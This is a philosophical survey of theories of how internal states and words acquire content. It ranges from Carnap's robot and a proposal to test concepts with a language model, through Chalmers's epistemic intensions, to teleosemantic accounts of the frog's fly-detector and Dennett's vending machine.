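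The robot has a language, although it needs no other robots. To apply the method to a state of a system without a language, an investigator would have to ask "when does state *s* occur?" instead of "when does it affirm 'Q'?" The investigator could no longer use input C, or input B, because input B's descriptions consist of predicates. The investigator could still calculate which possible objects, including unicorns, would produce *s*.

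Without input B, however, we cannot distinguish how a thing looks from what it is. With it, the robot might say yes when shown a good model of a horse but no to the description "a model of a horse". If *s* occurs in response to both the horse and the model, there is no second kind of answer to show that one response was a mistake. Assent is also missing, because Carnap's robot says yes in answer to a question about a predicate, whereas *s* might occur without classifying anything. Carnap also assumes that the relevant condition concerns observable properties of objects, but a calculation that runs from an object through light and lenses to *s* would equally support a condition about the light.

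### A language model in the robot's place

Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, proposes to carry out Carnap's test with a large language model. The prompt contains a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, both in ordinary language, and asks whether the individual is in the concept's extension. The model replies with a statement. In the formal version, *W* is a set of possible worlds, *D* is a set of individuals, and the intension of a predicate *P* with *k* places is a function from each world to a set of *k*-tuples of individuals:

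*I_P* : *W* → 𝒫(*Dᵏ*)

The definition in the prompt is meant to make the model compute this function.

Allen's paper describes a method and its uses but gives no figures for how accurately a model performs the test. One use is in conceptual engineering, the project of improving the concepts people use. Someone who proposes a new definition could compare the model's classifications with the facts in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. Allen accepts that the method depends on whether the model captures the concept's meaning, which is disputed. For this purpose, Allen assumes that a model's training text connects its words to the world indirectly.

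Allen's procedure differs from Carnap's in that the user defines the predicate, so the answers show how the model applies a condition that somebody else has stated. Carnap's investigator does not tell the robot what its predicate means, because that is what the investigator wants to discover. Leaving out the definition and asking about imaginary cases, as the linguist does with Karl, would be closer to Carnap's test. But even then the questions would concern English words, which a linguistic community uses.

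Having the blueprint also helps less than Carnap expected. Anyone with a model's parameters can calculate its response to any prompt, but they usually do this by running the model on it. This gives answers one at a time, as questioning Karl does, whereas Carnap valued structural knowledge because it could reveal the general condition behind the answers.

### What a thinker would conclude

Carnap's test depends on what a speaker would say, whereas Chalmers's depends on what a thinker could rationally conclude and applies to thoughts as well as words. *The Nature of Narrow Content* defines a scenario as a completely specific hypothesis about how the world might be that a priori reasoning (reasoning that needs no further evidence) cannot rule out. For most purposes, a centred world, the argument of a primary intension, can represent a scenario. The thinker supposes that a scenario is actual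 and asks whether the thought is then true. The scenario verifies the thought if accepting the scenario would lead by a priori reasoning to accepting the thought, and falsifies it if the same reasoning would lead to rejecting the thought. The resulting function from scenarios to truth values is the thought's epistemic intension, which Chalmers also calls its epistemic content.

A scenario in which the lakes and the pool contain H₂O verifies the thought "there is water in my pool", and so does one in which they contain XYZ. A scenario in which the lakes contain XYZ and the pool contains only a small residue of H₂O falsifies the thought, because anyone who accepts that this scenario is actual has to conclude that water is XYZ and that there is none in the pool.

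Chalmers restricts the description of a scenario to words whose meaning would be the same on Earth and Twin Earth, together with "I" and "now", which locate the thinker. This excludes "water", which would settle the answer in advance. The test also relies on the verdict the thinker would reach by ideal reasoning, not the actual verdict, because no human being could take in a complete scenario and people make mistakes. In *The Components of Content* (2002), Chalmers suggests imagining that the thinker has a supercomputer that stores the information and does the necessary calculations. One drawback is that all mathematical truths get the same epistemic intension, true in every scenario, however hard some of them are to prove. Chalmers accepts this for ideal content and thinks a stricter notion of what reasoning can establish would yield finer distinctions.

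Epistemic content is meant to be narrow, meaning that any exact internal duplicate of the thinker shares it. If Oscar and Twin Oscar each suppose that the third scenario is actual, both should conclude that there is no water in the pool. Chalmers holds that a brain in a vat in the same internal state would reason in the same way. The first premise of his general argument is that if reasoning alone can justify one person's thought, it can also justify the corresponding thought of a duplicate. The second is that when a person supposes that a scenario is actual, a duplicate in the corresponding state supposes the same scenario, because the scenario's description is neutral. It follows that a scenario verifies one thought if and only if it verifies the other.

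### Systems that cannot consider scenarios

A fox cannot suppose that the lakes are full of XYZ. This alone does not show that its perceptual states lack epistemic intensions, since no person can consider a complete scenario either. But people can draw conclusions from partial descriptions, and Chalmers's idealisation extends this ability. The fox seems to have no such ability to extend. For its perceptual state to have an epistemic intension, the state would have to be able to appear in a conditional such as "if the world is like this, then that is a vole".

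Imagining the fox with the power to reason does not by itself fix the intension, because there are many ways to add that power. One improved fox might conclude that an animal is a vole only if it has the right ancestry, while another might count anything small, warm and edible as a vole. Unless something about the present fox favours one of these additions, the intension comes from whoever chose the addition.

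A causal function from environments to extensions is much easier to find. For a state *s*, let *g(e)* be the set of things in environment *e* that would produce *s* if the system encountered them. A fox's perceptual state has such a function, and so does the ringing of a smoke alarm. The table compares Chalmers's verdicts on the pool with the behaviour of a simple detector that responds to any clear, drinkable liquid.

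| Liquid in the lakes | Liquid in the pool | "There is water in my pool" | Detector at the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | True | On |
| XYZ | XYZ | True | On |
| XYZ | Residue of H₂O | False | On |

The detector differs from the thinker in the last row because its response does not depend on the lakes. An engineer could correct this by making it compare the pool with a sample from the nearest lake. Its responses would then match Chalmers's verdicts in all three rows.

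*g* also does not allow for error, which is a harder problem to fix. If a decoy produces the fox's state, the decoy belongs to *g(e)* by definition. But a person who learned that it was a decoy would conclude that it was not a vole. The causal function also requires the system to be present in the environment, at least hypothetically, but the thought "someone is thinking" is false in a scenario without thinkers. Finally, one state has many causal functions, one for each link in the kind of causal chain Davidson described.

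Daniel Dennett's idea of a notional world offers a less crude function. Chalmers quotes Dennett's description of a notional world as the class of environments to which the organism, as currently constituted, is best fitted. For a fox that lives on voles, that class would exclude an environment full of decoys. Chalmers objects that fitness doesn't require true beliefs, since a pessimist may do better in a world where the pessimist's beliefs are false. The objection also seems to apply to simpler creatures. A rabbit that flees from every shadow might be well adapted to a place where few shadows are hawks. Fitness also belongs to the whole organism, so it would take a further argument to derive the content of one particular state from it.

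### Taking a word back

Cohnitz and Haukioja focus more on why outside facts matter to some words and not others than on which function a word has. In their 2013 paper, *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, they distinguish two disputes that philosophers often treat as one. The first is whether facts outside the speaker help to determine what a word refers to. Externalists say they do for "water", though not for a word like "bachelor". The second is about what makes "water" a word of this kind. Meta-internalists hold that the speaker's own psychological states do, and meta-externalists deny it. Cohnitz and Haukioja defend meta-internalism and hold that it fits well with externalism about "water". On their version, the relevant states are dispositions to apply and interpret the word in actual and hypothetical circumstances.

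Suppose two English speakers on Earth, Ana and Ben, each look at a glass of XYZ and say "that's water". They then learn that its chemical structure differs from that of the liquid in the lakes and taps around them. Ana says she was mistaken. Ben understands the chemistry equally well but stands by what he said, because for him any clear, drinkable liquid of that sort is water. Neither would change their mind on reflection or defer to anyone else.

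On Cohnitz and Haukioja's view, Ana's word applies only to H₂O, so her first statement was false. Ben's word applies to both liquids, so his statement was true. They had these dispositions before they heard the news, and their words would have differed in reference even if they had never heard it. If each had a duplicate on Twin Earth, the word of Ana's duplicate would apply only to XYZ, while the word of Ben's duplicate would still apply to both liquids. A difference between Ana and Ben therefore makes the reference of her word, but not his, depend on surroundings. In the two-dimensional table, Ana's word has two different rows and Ben's has two identical ones.

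*Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, a later paper by Cohnitz and Haukioja, distinguishes three kinds of corrective disposition. Speakers may revise what they have said when they learn more about the things in question, when they find that experts use the word differently, or when they think again. To show that words differ, Cohnitz and Haukioja imagine that scientists find a neural structure in nearly all bachelors and a few married women. We would not start calling those women bachelors. But if a small fraction of what we call gold had a different atomic number from the rest, and some greenish metal had the same atomic number as most gold, Cohnitz and Haukioja expect that we would reclassify both.

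They acknowledge that this is an empirical prediction. In several experiments they review, participants sometimes classified by hidden structure and sometimes by appearance, and some accepted pairs of sentences that seemed to contradict each other. Cohnitz and Haukioja reply that most of these experiments recorded only first reactions. One of the two remembers deciding as a first-year student that XYZ was water, and soon feeling that this had been a mistake. Their reply is a fair point about the experiments, but it leaves open how many people are like Ana.

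Their main argument against meta-externalism concerns communication. They imagine people who use each name for whoever fits a description the speaker has in mind, and who interpret one another accordingly. Suppose that some outside fact nevertheless made the names refer through their causal history. When the description and the history picked out different people, speakers would say false things but still pass on the information they wanted to. The supposed reference of the names would not help explain how they communicate.

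This argument is persuasive for words, but the fox doesn't use its perceptual states to communicate with other foxes. To extend the argument to those states, a meta-internalist would have to show that outside facts are also unnecessary for explaining how a state guides the system's own behaviour. Someone who thinks that evolutionary history determines what perceptual states refer to would not accept this.

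Cohnitz and Haukioja also reject the idea that an unconscious theory of meaning in the brain determines how words refer. They argue that if Martians used and interpreted names exactly as we do, but through very different psychological processes, the same theory of reference should apply to them. By the same reasoning, the theory could apply to a machine that was not built like a person. The machine's internal structure would matter because of the dispositions it produced, as in Carnap's treatment of the robot. *Foundations for metasemantics* (Cohnitz and Haukioja 2025) is a book-length defense of meta-internalism against other views, including those that appeal to the community.

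In a note to the paper on natural kinds, Cohnitz and Haukioja say that their account can also cover "expressions in the lingua mentis", the symbols of an inner language. An inner symbol could then refer as Ana's word does if its owner were disposed to revise how it applied the symbol. But without speech, revision is hard to tell from a mere change of response, as with the fox and the moss. Revision would be easier to recognise in an animal that kept something like a map of where voles live and deleted an entry after a closer look.

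Even such an animal might be more like Ben than like Ana. Cohnitz and Haukioja discuss Ethan, a three-year-old who has learned the name "Peter" from adults talking about the apostle. If Ethan cannot conceive that "Peter" might refer to somebody he knows nothing about, they doubt that a causal chain alone makes his word refer to the apostle. By the same standard, a fox's state would not be about a hidden nature unless the fox were disposed to treat appearances as an unreliable guide to it.

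### Mistakes and limits

Carnap's definition has trouble with ordinary mistakes, such as Boghossian's example of taking a cow for a horse on a dark night. If Karl is willing to call the cow "Pferd", the cow meets the condition. Carnap mentions factual errors only as something that might mislead the linguist, and does not explain what makes them errors. His use of descriptions helps, since Karl would presumably refuse to apply "Pferd" to "a cow that looks like a horse in the dark". But it helps only with subjects who understand descriptions, and it doesn't address faulty reasoning. Under Carnap's definition, a robot that mishandled long descriptions would count as having predicates with peculiar intensions rather than as making mistakes.

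The blueprint cannot show that one of Blackburn's two calculators is malfunctioning, because the two are physically identical and calculating from their structure gives the same result for both.

Chalmers's test deals with both kinds of failure. Someone with full information would not mistake a cow for a horse, and an ideal reasoner would not forget to carry and could complete a sum of any length. But the idealisation assumes what Kripke's sceptic questions, because whether ideal reasoning leads someone from "68 + 57" to 125 depends on whether that person's concept is plus or quus. Chalmers starts from thoughts that already stand in rational relations to one another, and does not try to explain how physical states come to stand in those relations. He expects that reducing anything like epistemic content to natural facts would be "a major project in its own right". So his account can describe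 the content of a thought, but it cannot by itself explain why an animal's state or an activation has one content rather than another.

Cohnitz and Haukioja's view falls between these two. They consider two speakers who each call some married men "bachelors". One would take this back on reconsidering, so those uses don't count against the standard meaning. The other would insist, and therefore means something different by the word. By the same test, calling the cow a "horse" is a mistake, since the speaker would withdraw the word in daylight. Unlike Chalmers, they don't require people to be able to predict their own verdicts. Someone might expect to go on calling XYZ "water" and then stop after encountering it. The view relies on what the person would actually do, which makes it easier to apply to systems that cannot suppose anything.

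But corrections can be mistaken too. A false laboratory report might lead Ana to stop calling a glass of H₂O "water". The obvious remedy is to count only the corrections she would make with accurate information and careful attention, but this reintroduces some of Chalmers's idealisation. Also, no one has dispositions to correct a sum that is too long to read. Cohnitz and Haukioja admit that their account is vulnerable to Kripke's argument, but doubt that it is decisive. They also leave open whether corrective dispositions make a use correct or are only good evidence that it is. If they are only evidence, something else must determine which uses are correct.

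### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in *Narrow Content* (2018) that no interesting kind of content is narrow, and they summarise the argument in *Précis of narrow content* (2020). If content is narrow, thoughts that are internally alike must have the same content. Content and circumstances together should also determine whether a thought is true. But two duplicates in one world can have matching thoughts of which only one is true, so the circumstances have to include the thinker. They also have to include the time, because a woman whose inner life repeats exactly could have a true thought on one occasion and a matching false one on another.

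The case of Mirror Man shows that these additions are not enough. He is perfectly symmetrical, and each thought on his left side has a twin on his right. In the version in Jerzak's (2020) *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, he sees the philosopher Kit Fine on one side and a perfect wax copy on the other, and judges each to be human. Only one judgement is true, although the two are internally alike and he makes them at the same time. So if the circumstances include only a world, a thinker and a time, the two thoughts cannot have the same content.

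We could add the thought itself to the circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne agree that this would avoid the contradiction, but they think it makes narrow content too easy to get, because we could then assign the same content to every thought and attribute every difference in truth to the added item.

Several replies challenge the set-up. Jerzak points out that philosophers who ascribe beliefs to whole agents to explain their behaviour may deny that there are two separate thoughts in the halves of one brain. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to distinguish indexical thoughts, such as those about "this" or "me", from other thoughts. By contrast, Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, argues that a more traditional framework than theirs would strengthen the case against internalism.

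In the most convincing reply, *Narrow Content*, a review of the book, Chalmers grants that Mirror Man refutes accounts whose scenarios mark only a person and a time. But he argues that this does not make content depend on the environment. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy, who thinks of each of two people there that this person is being observed. Somebody outside the galaxy is observing only one of them. One thought is therefore true and the other false, although the galaxy's two sides are qualitatively alike. The thoughts differ because they are about different individuals, so their difference in truth does not show that the thinker refers to these people because of something outside the galaxy.

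Similarly, Mirror Man's thoughts may differ because they involve different individual experiences of his. One is roughly about whatever causes *this* experience, and the other about whatever causes *that* one. An exact duplicate would have distinct experiences, however similar, so this content is not narrow in the strict sense, but it depends on nothing outside the thinker. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, defend a similar reply. They answer the objection that narrow content is too easy to come by, arguing that it must be content the thought actually represents, not just content a philosopher could assign to it.

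Chalmers considers another of the book's examples a harder challenge. We seem able to know by reasoning alone that Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular. It is not obvious why, if each occurrence of the name in this thought refers to whatever caused that occurrence. Chalmers suggests that the two occurrences belong to a single mental type, and that their content involves the type. Mirror Man's two thoughts would involve different types. The suggestion seems workable, but it requires an account of what makes two occurrences belong to the same type, and spelling can't settle this for states that nobody writes or speaks.

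The Mirror Man case is compatible with meta-internalism. Cohnitz and Haukioja claim only that internal dispositions determine *how* an expression refers, which allows two expressions to refer in the same way to different things. The case is also compatible with Carnap's account of predicates, since Mirror Man can use "human" with the same intension on both sides.

Cases like this are common among machines. Two copies of a program may be in the same state while their cameras point at different objects. Chalmers's reply allows a single rule to cover both, such as "whatever is causing this state", because the particular state is part of the rule's input. But the complaint that suitable functions are too easy to find also applies to the causal function *g*. Every state of every system has many such functions, so the existence of one does not show that the state represents anything. Bourget and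 Mendelovici are right to add that the state must really have the content in question, but if its owner can neither reason with the state nor revise it, we still need to explain why it has that content.

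## Reference fixed by causes, information and function

Carnap, Chalmers, and Cohnitz and Haukioja all start with a subject who can answer questions, reason or take back a word. Other theories start with the causes and effects of an internal state, so they can apply to creatures that do none of these things. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains why words are a poor model for such states. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats, but applying the same explanation to those thoughts would lead to a regress.

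Philosophers often test these theories on the frog. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, its visual system produces a signal and its tongue darts out. Usually the frog catches a fly, but it will also catch and swallow a lead pellet tossed at it, a case that Dennett discusses in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). The frog seems to have made a mistake. A theory of content should explain either what makes this a mistake or why it only seems to be one.

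### Causes without errors

On the simplest causal theory, *R* refers to whatever causes it. If a bee makes the frog snap, the theory implies that *R* refers to flies or bees, so the frog has made no mistake. A decoy raised the same difficulty for the fox. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives states contents joined by "or" when their contents should be simpler.

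Replacing causes with correlations doesn't explain what fixes reference. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for something on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Correlation therefore cannot explain what has gone wrong. It also gives a state too many contents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture.

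Fred Dretske began with a strict definition of information and then added function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives his definition of indication, which amounts to this:

- *R* indicates *C* if and only if *C* obtains and P(*C* | *R*) = 1, given certain background conditions.

By this definition, nothing can indicate a falsehood. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ringing does not indicate that someone is pressing the button. Dretske therefore proposed a different condition for representation:

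- *R* represents *C* if and only if *R* has the function of indicating *C*.

A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a damaged heart does. Most of these philosophers hold that a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured ancestral hearts for doing so, which requires no designer's intention. If *R* has the function of indicating flies, it still has that function when a pellet triggers it, so the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

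Dretske saw that this leaves open what the function is. Some ocean bacteria need water with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was, or that the magnets correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured the magnets because they led the bacteria to safe water by following the field, so appealing to selection supports both descriptions.

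Dretske's first answer was to require learning. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, its state could not represent a fixed list of cues. Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp division between a learning period, when the state is acquiring its content, and a later period, when it can be wrong, and he questioned whether there is one. Under this requirement, innate perceptual states would also lack definite content, including the frog's signal if the frog does not have to learn it.

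Fodor wanted to explain error without functions. The cow that someone takes for a horse on a dark night causes the thought "horse" only because there is already a connection between horses and that thought. Horses would cause the thought even if cows never did. Fodor's theory, known as asymmetric dependence, generalises this:

- *R* refers to *F*s if *F*s cause *R* and other things cause *R* only because *F*s do, while *F*s would still cause *R* if the other things did not.

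Fodor's theory does not count the frog's response to a pellet as a mistake. If all flies turned white, they might stop causing *R*, but dark pellets would still cause it. If the frog's eye stopped responding to small dark moving things, neither flies nor pellets would cause it. The frog's responses to flies and to pellets both depend on its response to small dark moving things, so by Fodor's formula *R* should refer to small dark moving things.

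Dennett argues that the original problem also arises for people. He asks how Fodor can establish whether his own thought "horse" is about only horses, or also about other quadrupeds that look like them. He thinks Fodor has to rely either on introspection or on what the thought is for, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

### Producers, consumers and tasks

Ruth Millikan considers what uses a representation as well as what causes it. On her theory, a representation passes between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to work together. In the frog, the visual system produces *R*, and the mechanisms that control the tongue consume it in order to get food into the frog. The content of *R* is what *R* had to correspond to for these mechanisms to succeed in the way they did when they helped ancestral frogs survive.

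- *R* represents *C* if *R*'s correspondence with *C* is a Normal condition for *R*'s consumer to perform its function.

Millikan capitalizes "Normal" because the word refers to how the consumer worked on the occasions that explain why the consumer exists. Those occasions may not have been the most common ones. For the frog, the condition is that there is food at that place and time. A pellet makes *R* false, even if experimenters toss so many pellets that most occurrences of *R* are false. The same analysis applies to signals between animals. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. The splash represents danger because diving was useful when there was danger, although many splashes may be false alarms.

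Frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to survive, but these were present whether or not *R* occurred, so a defender of Millikan can exclude them. Some other conditions are harder to exclude. The fly had to be free of infection, and no crow could be nearby, so *R* might seem to represent uninfected food with no crow around. Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives nothing that carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system cannot have the function of producing signals that correspond to such a specific condition. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on the producer.

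Karen Neander makes the producer central. Her formula for sensory representations, slightly simplified, has two parts:

- *R* represents *C* if natural selection favoured the sensory system for producing *R* in response to *C*.
- If selection also favoured producing *R* in response to something nearer, such as light, *R* represents *C* only if responding to the nearer thing was the means of responding to *C*, and not the reverse.

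The second part prevents *R* from representing light on the retina, because frogs respond to light in order to respond to objects, and not the other way round. On this account, *R* does not represent nourishment either. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nourishment as such, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had. Neander concludes that *R* represents something small, dark and moving. The frog is then right about the pellet, but it can still be wrong about other things. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

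Shea starts with tasks. A system has a task function when it produces some outcome robustly, and natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised it. Robustness means producing the outcome in response to various inputs and in various external conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes meets it minimally. In outline:

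- *R* represents *C* if *R* stands in an exploitable relation to *C*, such as a correlation, and this relation directly explains how the system performs its task function.

The exploitable relation can also be structural, as when relations among parts of a map match relations among places. If the frog's task is to catch food, it seems to succeed because *R* correlates with food at a certain place. Shea's theory would then give a verdict closer to Millikan's than to Neander's.

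### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

The choice of content determines which of the frog's responses are mistakes. The table assumes that the frog can digest the bee.

| Content of *R* | Fly | Bee | Lead pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| There is food | Correct | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| There is something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mistake |

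Evolutionary history alone does not determine which row is correct. When an ancestral frog caught a fly and survived because of it, what it caught was a fly, was food, and was small, dark and moving. Its appearance explains why the frog's tongue shot out, and its nutritional value explains why catching it was good for the frog. Because flies were common, things with this appearance were often nutritious. To select a row, a theory has to specify which part of this explanation fixes reference.

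The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a story to show that Millikan selects the wrong part. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would willingly join a group of them if somebody put a red flag among them.

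Millikan accepts this consequence. She asks how else a tortoise could represent food, since nutritiousness is invisible and cannot by itself cause a perceptual state. Neander's theory gives the result Pietroski wants. Neander argues that it also suits the science of vision, which describes how animals first register the surface features of objects.

Both sides describe something real. "Red" predicts what a kimu will approach, and "no snorf here" explains why there are kimu that approach red things. "Small, dark and moving" predicts what a frog will snap at, and "food" explains why frogs snap. Someone who wants a single content has to say whether content is meant to predict what an animal responds to or to explain why it responds that way. Otherwise, there may be a fact that *R* concerns something catchable at a certain place, but no further fact about whether it represents that thing as food.

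### A coin machine goes to Panama

Dennett argues for a general conclusion of this kind with the example of a drinks machine that accepts U.S. quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a physical state he calls Q, and certain worthless metal discs do so just as reliably. Entering Q in response to a disc counts as a mistake because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters. As with Blackburn's two calculators, the mechanism alone does not make it a mistake.

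Panama's quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 look different from U.S. quarters, but standard vending machines can't tell them apart because American mints struck both from the same stock. Somebody could therefore take the machine to Panama and use it there without changing anything inside it. The table gives Dennett's verdicts, which he bases on Millikan's account of function.

| Stage | What the accepting state refers to | If a U.S. quarter goes in | If a quarter-balboa goes in |
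|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | U.S. quarters | Correct | Mistake |
| First coin in Panama, if the holder of the Pepsi franchise chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas | Quarter-balboas | Mistake | Correct |
| First coin in Panama, if the machine arrived by accident | Nothing | Neither | Neither |
| Later coins in Panama, once someone has put the machine to use | Quarter-balboas | Mistake | Correct |

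The physical state is the same in every row. Dennett also imagines giving the machine a counter that records its ten years in the United States. The counter would be a simple memory, but it is hard to see why it should make accepting the first Panamanian coin a mistake.

Few philosophers object to these verdicts for a machine. Fodor, Dretske, Searle, Burge and Kripke can all agree that its states mean something only because people use it for a purpose. According to Dennett, they think people are different. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet of schmorses, animals that look exactly like horses but belong to another kind. Jones sees one. On their view, there is a fact about whether he mistakenly believes that he sees a horse or correctly believes that he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. (He might also have neither belief.)

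Dennett denies that there must be a fact about exactly what a state represents. He argues that what a state means depends on what it is for, which in organisms depends on natural selection. But natural selection does not represent purposes, so there are no intentions to consult when two accounts of a state's function are both well supported. Dennett concludes that in such cases nothing deeper makes one of them right.

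He anticipates the reply that people, unlike machines, have meanings of their own. In his thought experiment, someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 builds a robot to protect them in the meantime. The robot has to find energy, make plans and form alliances with other robots. If artefacts can only have meanings derived from their makers, all of the robot's plans have derived meanings. But natural selection built people in a similar way, as machines for preserving genes, so human meanings are derived too.

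The robot is a good reason to doubt that human thoughts get their content in an entirely different way from the states of machines, but not to think that derived content is indefinite. In the United States, the machine's accepting state is definitely about quarters, even though that content derives from its users. Two accounts of a function can also be equally well supported simply because evidence has been lost. We might never learn whether a certain ancestral frog ate mostly flies or mostly beetles, but there would still be a fact about which it ate more of.

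Dennett's conclusion is more persuasive in cases that complete evidence would not settle. In another of his examples, the members of a tribe use "glug" for an explosive gas they find in marshes. All the gas they have encountered is methane, and they know no chemistry. Someone shows them acetylene, and they call it "glug". Methane is a natural kind, but so is gaseous hydrocarbon, which includes both methane and acetylene. Dennett holds that nothing about the tribe's past behaviour or present dispositions determines whether they have made a mistake. The choice between food and small dark moving things looks similar, because knowing everything about ancestral frogs would not settle it without a further principle.

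### What the consumer's job contributes

The theories in this section can seem to drop the first step of the two-step account, in which something fixes an intension *I*. They don't require the frog to have any condition in mind, and Millikan explicitly rejects the idea that descriptions determine what concepts apply to. On this reading, a causal or historical relation connects *R* directly with things or properties in the world, such as food.

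But Millikan's theory also provides a plausible replacement for the first step. The consumer's job imposes a condition, roughly that something is present that would feed the frog in the way that earlier catches did. The environment determines what meets it, such as flies in one pond and small beetles in another. For an environment *e*, then:

*I(e)* = the things in *e* that would allow the consumer to do its job in the Normal way.

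The function *I* differs from the causal function *g* in the previous section, which includes everything that would produce *R*. A pellet belongs to *g(e)* but not to *I(e)*, so the frog can be wrong. The objection that such functions are too easy to find is also weaker here. Many functions agree with *I* in every pond where frogs have lived, including one that switches from food to pebbles next year. But "food" explains why earlier frogs survived, while "food until next year, then pebbles" does not. This partly answers Kripke's sceptic, if we grant that some properties really explain more than others.

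The consumer can also determine some of what usage determines for the word "water". Past successful catches serve as the samples, and whatever made them useful sets the standard of sameness, so flies and beetles both count if both were useful. But the consumer's job does not determine whether *R* is rigid. In a pond whose insects had an alien chemistry but nourished frogs equally well, *R* would be correct if it worked like "the watery stuff", but false if it worked like "water", because those insects are not of the kind that fed the frog's ancestors. The "watery stuff" reading seems better, since nothing in the frog's behaviour or the consumer's job requires a hidden nature.

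Dennett's machine shows a difficulty with treating the job as an intension. The part that releases the drink is the consumer of the accepting state. If its job is to exchange drinks for valid local coins, the state has one intension, which picks out quarters in the United States and quarter-balboas in Panama. Accepting the first quarter-balboa would then be correct even if the machine arrived in Panama by accident, contrary to Dennett's verdict. If the part's job is to detect U.S. quarters, moving the machine changes neither the intension nor the extension until someone gives the part a new job. While the machine stays in the United States, both descriptions of the job fit its work equally well. The machine's owner might be able to say which was intended, but representations produced by natural selection have no designer who could say.

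The consumer's job can supply an intension only as definite as the job itself. This intension also differs from the kind that Chalmers attributes to thinkers, because two physically identical frogs could have different intensions if their ancestors had eaten different things. Past environments help to determine which intension a frog has, and the present environment serves as the argument of that intension.

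A consumer such as the frog's tongue acts on *R* but, unlike a speaker, does not dispute it. Practical failure takes the place of correction, through natural selection or learning. In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan illustrates learning with a dog called Rover, who has to handle cats and rabbits differently because a cat may turn and scratch while a rabbit may dive into the brush. If Rover learns to deal with both successfully, that is evidence that he is sorting them correctly. Millikan adds, against Davidson, that people can also check a judgement by making it again from another angle or with another sense, so agreement with oneself can partly replace agreement with others.

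### Real kinds and success rates

If the consumer's job leaves several kinds as candidates for the referent, perhaps facts about the world can narrow the choice, but only if some kinds are privileged independently of anyone's interests. Millikan and Robert Rupert each defend a version of this idea.

Millikan's *Thoughts of Real Kinds* argues that dogs, water and even chairs are real kinds, which are more than collections of similar things. Dogs resemble one another because they share ancestors, samples of water because of their molecular structure, and chairs because people copy earlier chairs and make them to fit human bodies. By contrast, there is no reason why one red triangular object should taste like the next. Thoughts about real kinds are useful because what someone learns from one member is likely to apply to others.

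A mind can represent such a kind without using any particular set of properties to define it. Some people recognise red pines by their bark and others by their needles, and Helen Keller probably recognised dogs by smell. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, compares having a concept of cats to pointing at them. A child can greatly change how she identifies cats without changing her concept's extension. What the concept refers to depends partly on where her ability to identify cats came from. Someone who learned to recognise water by interacting with H₂O has thoughts about H₂O, and would be mistaken if they identified XYZ as water.

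A concept's origins could thus make it rigid where its consumer's function does not. This does not settle the frog's case in favour of flies, however. Millikan holds that any animal that gathers practical knowledge about a kind over time can have concepts, but she distinguishes thoughts from representations that serve a single fixed use. If *R* only triggers the tongue, it is not a thought about a real kind.

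Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, replaces the origins of an ability with a statistic. His theory concerns symbols in a person's "language of thought", an inner system of mental symbols, and covers only basic symbols for natural kinds whose reference does not depend on the person's intentions. A likely example is an infant's symbol for objects. For a kind *K* and a symbol *t*, the success rate is

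(number of times *K*s have caused *t*) ÷ (number of times *K*s have caused any mental symbol at all).

The symbol refers to the kind with the highest success rate. Here is an invented case for someone's mental symbol HORSE.

| Kind | Times it caused any symbol | Times it caused HORSE | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Cows | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

In this case cows have caused HORSE slightly more often than horses, because the person lives among cows and often sees them in the dark. Yet HORSE refers to horses, since a horse nearly always causes that symbol and a cow seldom does. The theory also explains why TIGER does not refer to all mammals. Tigers are mammals, but most mammals cause other symbols, so mammals cause TIGER at a low rate.

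Cows on dark nights might also have a high success rate if they were treated as a separate kind. Rupert excludes them by considering only kinds that the non-intentional sciences recognise. He argues that a theory trying to explain reference in terms of those sciences has no reason to include other kinds, and that psychology works better on the assumption that natural kind symbols refer to natural kinds. His theory depends heavily on this restriction. Rupert himself is uneasy about a male chimpanzee's symbol for females with oestrus swelling, which is a combination of natural kinds. If such combinations count as kinds, opponents can construct others with success rates high enough to cause problems for the theory.

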